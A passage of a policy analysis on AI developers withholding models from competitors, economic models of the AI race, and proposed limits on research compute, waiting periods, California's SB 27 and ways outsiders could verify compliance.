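OpenAI had never officially offered its models in China, but many Chinese software developers used them anyway. When OpenAI announced that it would block their access, Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai immediately offered them free use of their own models and help with switching. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses through its own cloud service. The block therefore gave OpenAI's Chinese competitors new customers without completely cutting those competitors off from OpenAI's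 models.

Anthropic reduced Windsurf's access to Claude, with less than five days' notice, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of chips and wanted to save them for long-term customers. Windsurf bought what it could from other companies that sell Claude, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Gemini at a discount. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after Cognition bought the company in July. The cut hurt Windsurf because many of its users specifically wanted Claude, but there is no sign that it slowed anyone's frontier research.

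OpenAI lost little when Anthropic cut off its access to Claude two months later. Wired reported that OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models, and Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using its coding tools. Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for safety tests and comparisons, and OpenAI's researchers had their own models for everything else. OpenAI released GPT-5 within a week of Wired's report.

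The ban on Chinese-controlled companies had the largest known cost. It covered any company, wherever it was based, that was more than half owned by businesses from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have been 4% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which was then about $5 billion. Z.ai offered Claude's former customers a cheaper replacement. ByteDance removed Claude from its coding tool, Trae, but continued to offer other American models.

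Anthropic alleges that the five developers with published figures made about 190 million exchanges with Claude from March to July 2026, after the ban took effect. The ban lost Anthropic some honest customers without stopping the companies it most wanted to exclude from using its models.

### When a refusal could break competition law

A company can normally choose its customers, and it can refuse one for being a competitor. Competition law becomes relevant mainly when the seller dominates its market.

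American courts rarely force a company to supply a competitor. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and wouldn't even sell its competitor tickets at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had ended a profitable arrangement without a good business reason. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as close to the limit of what the law covers.

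In the European Union, the 1998 *Bronner* judgment set a demanding test for when a dominant company breaks competition law by refusing to supply a competitor. The product must be indispensable to the competitor, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from that competitor, and the company must have no objective justification. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court relaxed the first condition for platforms that their owners had built for other companies to use. A developer that invites other companies to build products on its model might come under the easier test.

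Anthropic would probably win most such cases today. OpenAI and Google sell comparable models, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic dominates the market or that Claude is indispensable. Its treatment of Windsurf resembles *Aspen Skiing* in one respect, since Anthropic cut off a paying customer, but it could cite the chip shortage as a reason. The risk would be greater for a developer that had the only model capable of a certain kind of research and refused to let competitors use it. That developer could cite safety as a justification, but it might have to prove that the danger was real and that a narrower limit wouldn't be enough.

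An agreement among several developers to refuse the same competitor is much riskier, because the law can treat it as a boycott even if none of them is dominant. Sharing information about fake accounts is easier to defend than agreeing on who may buy.

### When denial works

Withholding a model slows a competitor's research only if the competitor has no equally good alternative and can't get the model through someone else. Anthropic's refusal to serve OpenAI didn't meet the first condition, because OpenAI had its own frontier models. The ban on Chinese-controlled companies didn't meet the second, because resellers in China offered access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the list price, according to research cited by The Next Web. Competitors can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, a practice Martindale describes as harder to prevent than direct distillation.

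A limit on what a model will do is harder to get around than a limit on who may buy it. If Fable 5 won't help design an AI chip, it won't do so for a reseller's customer either, as long as the filter recognises the request. But such a limit doesn't block ordinary requests whose answers are useful for training, because a request to fix a program reads much the same whether the user wants the program or the training data.

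Withholding a model from the public meets the second condition best, because resellers then have nothing to sell. Withholding the Mythos models worked well, but not for long. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil them, yet by its own account a Chinese model rivalled Mythos at hacking in under six months. Once a competitor has or can buy an equally good model, continued withholding denies it very little.

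Withholding a model is also much more expensive than refusing to serve competitors. The ban on Chinese-controlled companies cost Anthropic a few per cent of its revenue, whereas a developer that keeps a model from everyone loses all the sales it would have made, except those that move to the developer's older models. Competitors may gain more by winning those lost sales than they lose by having less to copy, especially if they are close behind. Withholding is most likely to slow them if they are far behind and depend heavily on distillation.

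## How competitors respond when one developer holds back

When a developer keeps a model off the market, its competitors may speed up to win the customers it isn't serving, or slow down because they no longer have to keep up with it.

### Why a competitor might speed up or relax

Suppose Alder will finish a new model in March, and its competitor Birch will finish an equally good one in June. Birch could finish in March by spending an extra $2 billion. Alder is considering holding its model back until July.

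If Alder releases in March, hurrying saves Birch from spending three months with the weaker model. If Alder waits until July, Birch will have the best model on sale for one month at its normal pace, or for four months if it hurries. Birch's decision depends on what those three extra months are worth:

| | Cost of a month behind | Gain from a month ahead | If Alder releases in March | If Alder waits until July |
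|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch mainly hopes to win customers | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Hurrying saves $1.5 billion, so Birch doesn't hurry | Hurrying earns $3 billion, so Birch hurries |
| Birch mainly fears losing customers | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Hurrying saves $3 billion, so Birch hurries | Hurrying earns $1.5 billion, so Birch doesn't hurry |

The same restraint by Alder speeds Birch up by three months in one case and slows it down by three months in the other. The outcome depends on whether Birch gains more from being a month ahead than it loses from being a month behind, which in turn depends on whose customers are more willing to switch. If a month is worth more than about $670 million to Birch in both situations, Birch hurries whatever Alder does, and if a month is worth less than that in both, Birch never hurries.

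Alder finishes its model in March in every case, so delaying deployment doesn't directly change the frontier. The delay can affect it later if Birch puts more or less effort into the models that follow.

### Models of a race

Economists and philosophers have built several models of such races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus *s*, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

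A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of the *n* teams chooses

*s = µ / (e × n)*

or full precautions if that comes to more than 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. If enmity is only half as strong, the risk is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

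Adding competitors can make the race less dangerous. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With µ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues have all the teams choose at the same time, so nobody can hold back first. But their equations give the best response to a team that does. Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and the teams have no information about capability. If one team promises full precautions, the other's best response is to raise its own from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it no longer needs to take such large risks to win. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.

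The team that made the promise also does better on average. It wins a third of the time instead of half, but its wins are always safe. The promise has to be binding, because once the other team has relaxed, the first team would do best by lowering its own precautions to about 0.7.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a promise to slow down can help. In their model, companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people) divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, each spends a larger share on speed. If one company can convincingly promise to go slower and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where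 two of the researchers work. The promise helps because a catastrophe would hurt every company, whichever one caused it.

When more than a certain number of companies are racing to reach AGI, they keep racing even though each expects that reaching it will hurt the company more than help it. Dziuda's explanation is that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

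In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, so a restriction that reduced every developer's income would delay it. But when there are few companies, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because developers spend some of them on safety. In that case, the same restriction could delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

### How much one developer's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effects of one developer holding back. The paper models three developers racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them would wipe out everything all three stood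 to gain.

When all three race, they spend half of their compute on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. The rule that would be best for their joint profits cuts the share to 0.06%. The race then takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. If only one developer holds back, the others relax somewhat, but not nearly enough to match the common rule:

| Research share of the developer that holds back | Research share of each competitor | Risk if only one holds back | Risk if all three do |
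|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Under the strictest limit, one developer acting alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. These figures illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted the strength of the competition until the developers chose to use half their compute for research.

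All three models are about slower or safer research. A developer that finishes an AI system and delays only its release hasn't slowed its research. Its competitors might still respond as if it had, if they care about who reaches customers first.

### Close competitors and distant ones

In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, a competitor's response depends on its own chance of winning. If the prize is worth three times what a developer keeps without winning, competitors with more than a one-in-three chance also slow down, and those with a smaller chance speed up. If the multiple is eight instead of three, the threshold falls to one in four.

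A distant competitor gains little from working faster while a strong leader is far ahead, but it gains more if the leader slows down enough to give it a realistic chance of winning. A close competitor already has a good chance of winning, and the leader's slowdown improves that chance. The close competitor then has more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from taking risks.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that close and distant competitors respond differently. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. It treated an industry as more competitive if its companies earned less profit per pound of sales, and measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited by later patents. As competition increased, innovation rose and then fell, peaking where profits after financing costs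 were about 5% of sales.

One explanation for the pattern is how close companies are to each other. When companies are level, strong competition keeps their profits low, and even a small lead lets one of them escape this. A company that has fallen behind has less reason to try to catch up, because it would then face competition that leaves little profit for anyone. The pattern was also stronger in industries where companies had similar technology.

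Innovation can itself affect competition, so Aghion and colleagues also used policy changes that had little to do with innovation, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the creation of the European single market, and found the same pattern.

If this applies to AI, restraint by Anthropic would reduce the pressure on OpenAI and Google, and might encourage developers that are further behind. But the theory fits AI imperfectly, because it assumes that a follower automatically copies the leader's previous technology whenever the leader moves further ahead. The leader therefore gains nothing from research and does none, whereas leading AI developers do a great deal of it. The evidence also comes from patent counts in industries such as cars, steel and textiles, rather than from measurements of how fast technology improves.

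### What happens after the competitor catches up

A leader's restraint can also fail later, if the competitor catches up and keeps advancing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety improves steadily, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company's capability is ahead of safety. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its competitor's.

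In one example, a company with a small lead slows to a safe pace while its competitor races to catch up. If both then keep to that pace, the leader's restraint has made the race permanently safe. If the competitor keeps racing, the leader has to race again. It has then given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its expected profits are about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start.

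Racing is the only stable outcome if the risk of disaster is low, and keeping to the safe pace is the only stable outcome if the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, so what a company does depends on what it expects the other to do.

Companies have a harder time monitoring each other if they see only released models. A company can then build a large lead before its competitor notices, which makes cheating more attractive. A developer that withholds its models may cause the same problem even if it has slowed down, because its competitors can't tell.

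Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about each other's capabilities. In their model, however, each team chooses its precautions only once. It can't reward a competitor for slowing down or respond to one that cheats, so it uses information mainly to judge how hard it must compete.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) examines when two competing companies release AI models that they improve over time. The first to release gets the larger share of the market, so both release earlier than they would without competition. They can agree to wait longer if each can see what the other is doing and respond to cheating.

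A compulsory wait before release can make matters worse by leading companies to finish their work earlier. Suppose two companies would each release an AI system after twelve months, and a government then requires them to wait three months after declaring a system finished. In Qi's model, both declare their systems finished after nine months. The systems still come out after twelve months, but with three months less work. This result depends on companies no longer changing a system once they have declared it finished, so a rule that let them keep fixing faults during the wait would avoid much of the harm.

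### The first Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, the company explained this and said it didn't want to speed up AI progress.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red" and moved staff to AI products. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, and Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing the next day. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

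Anthropic held Claude back for at least six months before a competitor released something similar. This may have delayed the rush to release such systems by that long, but it couldn't prevent it. There is no sign that the decision led any competitor to slow down, and few people outside the company knew about it, so competitors could hardly have responded.

The rush that followed ChatGPT's release changed Google's and Microsoft's plans. It had less effect on GPT-4, because OpenAI had finished training that model in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT came out.

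OpenAI had its own "Code Red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests. According to Qi, Altman moved resources away from planned products to respond faster. These two cases are good evidence that a strong release can make competitors hurry, but weaker evidence that competitors slow down when a developer releases nothing.

### Mythos Preview and the November pause

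In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers could exploit them. Two months later, Anthropic put a similar model, Fable 5, on general sale.

The date when a competitor matched Mythos Preview is less certain. In late June, Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. If the comparison included Mythos, a competitor would have matched it less than three months after its announcement. Anthropic's warning about Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at the end of September and Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity both suggest a date later than June.

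None of these dates suggests that competitors eased off. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, but it did so because the White House asked it to. Competitors also had little reason to rush to take Anthropic's customers, because Anthropic kept selling its other models and most customers had never had access to Mythos.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and delayed training its next model. A long pause would give competitors a better opportunity than the limits on Mythos did, because Anthropic depends heavily on sales of its newest models.

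Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called in September for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support. But the pause was only days old in early December, so no competitor had had time to match a model that Anthropic held back under it, or to show by its release dates whether it was speeding up or slowing down.

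### Does restraint by one company help?

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its competitors kept going.

Kaplan's argument that stopping wouldn't help anyone is strongest when competitors are close behind and determined to race, because the company that stops then loses its lead and the frontier advances almost as before. But the models suggest that this claim is too strong. In Gan's example, one developer's restraint still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, and in the other models a credible promise can persuade competitors to take fewer risks. A developer that withdraws a promise loses some of this influence, because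 competitors have less reason to believe its next one.

Amodei thinks one company can also influence others by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes other companies to race too. He adds that Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

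David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, worries more about China. In June 2026, after the government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, he wrote that the United States had chosen to win the AI race by supporting innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he added, according to Axios. Chinese developers are only months behind and faced no such restrictions, so an American delay could help them catch up.

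Amodei responds to the China argument by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz, who agrees, reports that Amodei supports three bills meant to hold China back, including one on chip security. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives nearly the opposite response. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so Abiri sees little point in giving up safety for an advantage that won't last.

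The two replies concern different kinds of lead. The United States can have a lasting advantage in chips even if Chinese developers quickly match each model. But Abiri's figures partly support Sacks, since a delay of a few months matters more if the lead is only a few months long. Racing, however, leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues.

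Sacks's warning is also a weaker argument against limits on sales than against limits on research, because American developers can keep using a model they don't sell, and Chinese developers can't distil it. The main danger is that a long restriction would give Chinese companies customers and revenue that American companies need.

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, is among those who argue that public releases drive the AI race. A successful release shows investors that people want the product, and competitors must respond or lose customers. If this is right, a developer that holds back slows the race a little even when it acts alone, because it gives the others one less reason to hurry.

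The best argument that holding back does little to slow rivals is that another developer will usually release a similar model before long, as OpenAI did in 2022. A second argument is that AI progress has causes besides commercial deployment. For many years, for example, chips improved mainly because of demand from other products, such as video games. This second argument is weaker now that AI developers buy so many chips and, in Anthropic's case, pay for research with sales.

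Grace's argument also makes it harder to decide how open a developer should be about holding back. If Anthropic announces a powerful model and refuses to sell it, as it did with Mythos Preview, competitors learn that such a model is possible and may hurry to match it. If it says nothing, it avoids prompting them to hurry, but they won't know that it is holding back and so have no reason to do the same.

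## Limits on research compared with limits on sales

In the second half of 2026, several groups proposed slowing AI by limiting research directly. These proposals leave developers free to sell their models, and some would shift more chips to serving customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that each frontier developer should use at least 70% of its compute for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for research on making models more capable.

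A developer can serve customers with the chips it isn't allowed to use for research. It then keeps earning money from them, so the limit costs it less. The think tank IFP favours moving compute and staff towards customers and new applications if automated AI research becomes dangerous enough.

Limits on sales don't stop a developer from using its own models. Developers often use new models for research before releasing them, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop. A sales ban wouldn't restrict that use and could free more chips for it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* favors a hard cap on research compute over token taxes, which would make models more expensive to use.

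The drawback of pushing chips towards customers is that customers pay, and developers will spend some of that money on chips for research.

### Anthropic's six-week training delay

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thought the true figure was slightly higher.

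The estimate comes from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, where Eli Lifland works. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as automating all coding and becoming superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Its forecasts rest on assumptions about research, so they can't confirm that a limit works.

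The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still test ideas and improve existing models, then apply what they learn when the training run starts. The estimate depends mostly on how much research can go on without the new model. If many important experiments had to wait for it, the delay would be closer to six weeks.

### Waiting before using a new model for research

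Anthropic promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Neither wait stops a developer from selling the model, although Anthropic has separately paused general releases.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI). A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Lifland used earlier milestones and got similar results:

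| | AI matches the best human AI researchers | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The agreement is weak confirmation, because both sets of estimates come from the same group's model.

Because a 60-day wait applies to each new model, the delays can add up to more than 60 days. But each wait delays progress by much less than 60 days, because researchers keep using the previous model. By Greenblatt's equation, if a new model makes researchers 50% more productive and the previous one makes them 40% more productive, the new model speeds up research by only about 4%, so a 60-day wait for it sets research back about two days. If the new model instead made researchers twice as productive as the previous one does, the same wait would set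 research back about 19 days.

The result therefore depends heavily on how much each new model speeds up research, and also on when the rule starts and what counts as a new model. Lifland assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, and called this generous. A rule that covered only major new models would let developers use many improvements immediately.

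The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of models before losing control of them, and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, the six waits would gain only 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half of that, because they assume research continues during the waits. Häggström would rather Anthropic stopped trying to build superintelligence, whatever its competitors did.

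### A 15% cap on capabilities research

Dean and Larsen propose limiting the share of a developer's compute that goes to capabilities research. The limit covers experiments, training, producing training data and running AI agents that help with any of these. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

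In the example, an unrestricted developer uses 66%, which a 15% cap would cut by more than three quarters. Researchers would have both fewer experiments and fewer AI agents, so they couldn't easily make up for the loss of one with the other.

A cap on the percentage of compute used for research still lets research compute grow. If the developer's total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, 15% of the new total would equal 66% of the original total after about 13 months. Extra revenue from serving more customers could shorten that time. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would prevent this growth, but each year it would hold research further below what the developer could otherwise do.

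The estimate depends mainly on how much progress slows when research has less compute. The cap would initially cut the pace of progress to 23% of normal if that pace were proportional to compute, but only to 48% if it were proportional to the square root of compute. The cap would also slow progress less if researchers found ways to run useful experiments on fewer chips.

Dean and Larsen don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to agree on longer-lasting limits.

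### Why the estimates differ so much

| Limit | Who follows it | Estimated delay | What is delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one training run | Anthropic, once | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, after each frontier model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Every frontier developer, if it became law | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap | Developers that adopt it, or all of them by law | About a year | The intelligence explosion |

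The 2–3 days and the 37 days aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic delays a single training run, while the 37 days are for a developer that waits after each new model until it reaches superintelligence. Dividing the 37 days by Häggström's six generations gives about six days for each 14-day wait. That is still longer than the 2–3 days from the six-week delay, but the milestones are different and the number of generations is a guess.

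Whether other developers follow the same rule matters as much as the length of the wait. If only Anthropic waits, the frontier is delayed at most until the next developer catches up, which may take less than 37 days.

The estimates also depend on whether AI or compute has done more to speed up research. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute. If Tadepalli is right, limiting compute would slow research more than it would under METR's estimate, and making researchers wait for a better model would slow it less.

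According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026), a compute cap slows research immediately, while a deployment lag has more effect later. That makes sense because a lag slows research little while humans still do most of it. Lifland and Dean would ideally use both.

### One company or one country

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that one company could usefully pause even without an agreement. He proposes that the company stop its capabilities research and move the staff to safety and products. It could resume the research if competitors didn't pause too. This plan also protects sales, which would help the company survive the pause.

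Limits in only one country have a similar problem, because developers elsewhere can continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because it would have less to copy. By that estimate, even a complete American halt would delay the world's frontier by only about a year unless China also slowed down. The group thinks reducing risk to a very low level would require many years of slower development, and so probably an international agreement.

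In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is less worried about losing the lead, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A limit on research leaves American companies with those chips, which they could switch back to research if China came too close. A long ban on sales would put the lead at greater risk, because companies that lost their income would order fewer chips.

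### California's SB 27

In early December 2026, the California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would impose both a compute cap and a waiting period from April 1, 2027, but the cap's percentage and the number of days are still blank. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) hope it could gain a year or so, which they call quite optimistic. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

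The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations. At the rate they spent in early 2026, Z.ai and MiniMax would both stay below the spending threshold, so the bill would not cover them even if California could enforce it against them.

During the waiting period, a developer could sell a new model, test it and use it for safety work, but couldn't use it to speed up frontier research. Customers could therefore start using a model before the developer's capabilities researchers, who now often use it first. From July 2027, California's emergency services office could also limit the pace of development in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety.

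Lifland and colleagues describe several ways around the bill:

- **Smaller models.** The cap and the wait don't cover research with models trained on fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. Methods improve so quickly that a new model below the limit may be better than an older, larger one that has finished its wait.
- **Other companies.** A start-up could do research with a frontier developer's newest model and pass on what it learned. The compute wouldn't count towards the developer's cap.
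- **Choice of measure.** Developers could choose how to count computing power, and would naturally prefer a method that made their research share look small.

Developers would have to report how they use their compute, but independent checks of those reports wouldn't start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Only the state's attorney general could bring a case. Fines could reach the greater of $1 million a day for each violation or a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill doesn't yet specify.

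The law might come too late. One member of the AI Futures Project has a median forecast of May 2027, a month after the cap would start, for AI that can match the best human AI researchers. If development is slower than that, the bill has more time to work, and California has more time to close the loopholes.

### What a ban on sales would do in a similar model

An equation from Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes it possible to compare a cap with a ban on sales:

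*research pace = productivity of the current model × √(research share × total compute)*

Gan again assumes that going from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed. The developer uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Suppose a government bans all its sales and it moves the 45% to capabilities research. The equation then gives these results:

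| | Months to reach the goal | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 18 | None |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | 25.4 | 7.4 later |
| Sales ban, compute keeps doubling | 14.6 | 3.4 earlier |
| Sales ban, compute stops growing after six months | 17.2 | 0.8 earlier |
| Sales ban, compute stops growing immediately | 23.0 | 5.0 later |
| Sales ban, developer immediately loses half its chips and buys no more | 32.5 | 14.5 later |

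A ban on sales slows development only if it quickly cuts the developer off from new chips. If the developer had to give up chips immediately, the ban would slow it more than a cap on research would.

The ban looks stronger over a longer period because the developer would miss several more doublings of its compute. If the same goal were 36 months away, a ban that stopped compute growth after six months would delay it by about 27 months, while the cap would delay it by about nine. Assuming that growth stops after six months is harsh for a company like Anthropic, which has enough cash to keep buying chips for longer.

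The 45% that goes to customers in this example is also high. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at most 27% of compute spending went to serving paying customers. At that share, a ban would free fewer chips, and the early gain would be smaller and disappear sooner.

Gan's own calculations take the developer's supply of chips as given, and moving compute from customers to safety research does not change when any new capability arrives. A fixed chip supply is a reasonable assumption for a short restriction on a company with savings and long contracts. Over several years, however, lost sales could slow research, mainly by reducing the supply of chips, so the calculations above add different assumptions about that supply.

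A proper estimate of a sales ban's effect would need to include how fast lost revenue reduces chip orders, how much of that revenue investors and savings can replace, and how many of the freed chips suit research. It would also need to track where customers go, since their money could speed up a competitor. A cap on research compute is easier to model because it directly sets how much compute research can use.

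### How outsiders could check

A complete ban on selling a model is the easiest of these limits to check, because an inspector can look at what the developer offers and try to buy access. A ban on certain customers is much harder to check, because those customers can use resellers or false accounts, as Chinese users of Claude have done.

Checking compliance with a research cap requires detailed records from inside the company. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the amount and allocation of compute as verifiable by outsiders, partly because compute is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it. Dean and Larsen propose that developers log how many hours each chip spent on each job, who ran the job and what data it used. Developers would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects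 chosen at random from those they say don't improve capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research. A safety experiment can also reveal how to make a model more capable. A developer could also disguise research as serving customers by paying another company to use its model and return the results as training data. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak against a company determined to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer under a 15% cap could be using 21% for research.

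In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the forum user annawang (2026) suggests that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model to start a waiting period. The wait would begin on the day the auditor received the fingerprint, and until it ended the developer could use the model only for safety tests. The fingerprint would show when the version existed without revealing its parameters.

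But a fingerprint can't show that nobody is secretly running the model on other chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that even a waiting period requires checks on how a developer uses its compute.

A delay in training is simpler to check if an auditor has access to the company's systems. A large training run occupies thousands of connected chips for weeks, so the auditor could confirm that none had started. It would be harder to tell whether the company had used the same chips for many smaller experiments, but Anthropic's six-week delay allows those anyway.
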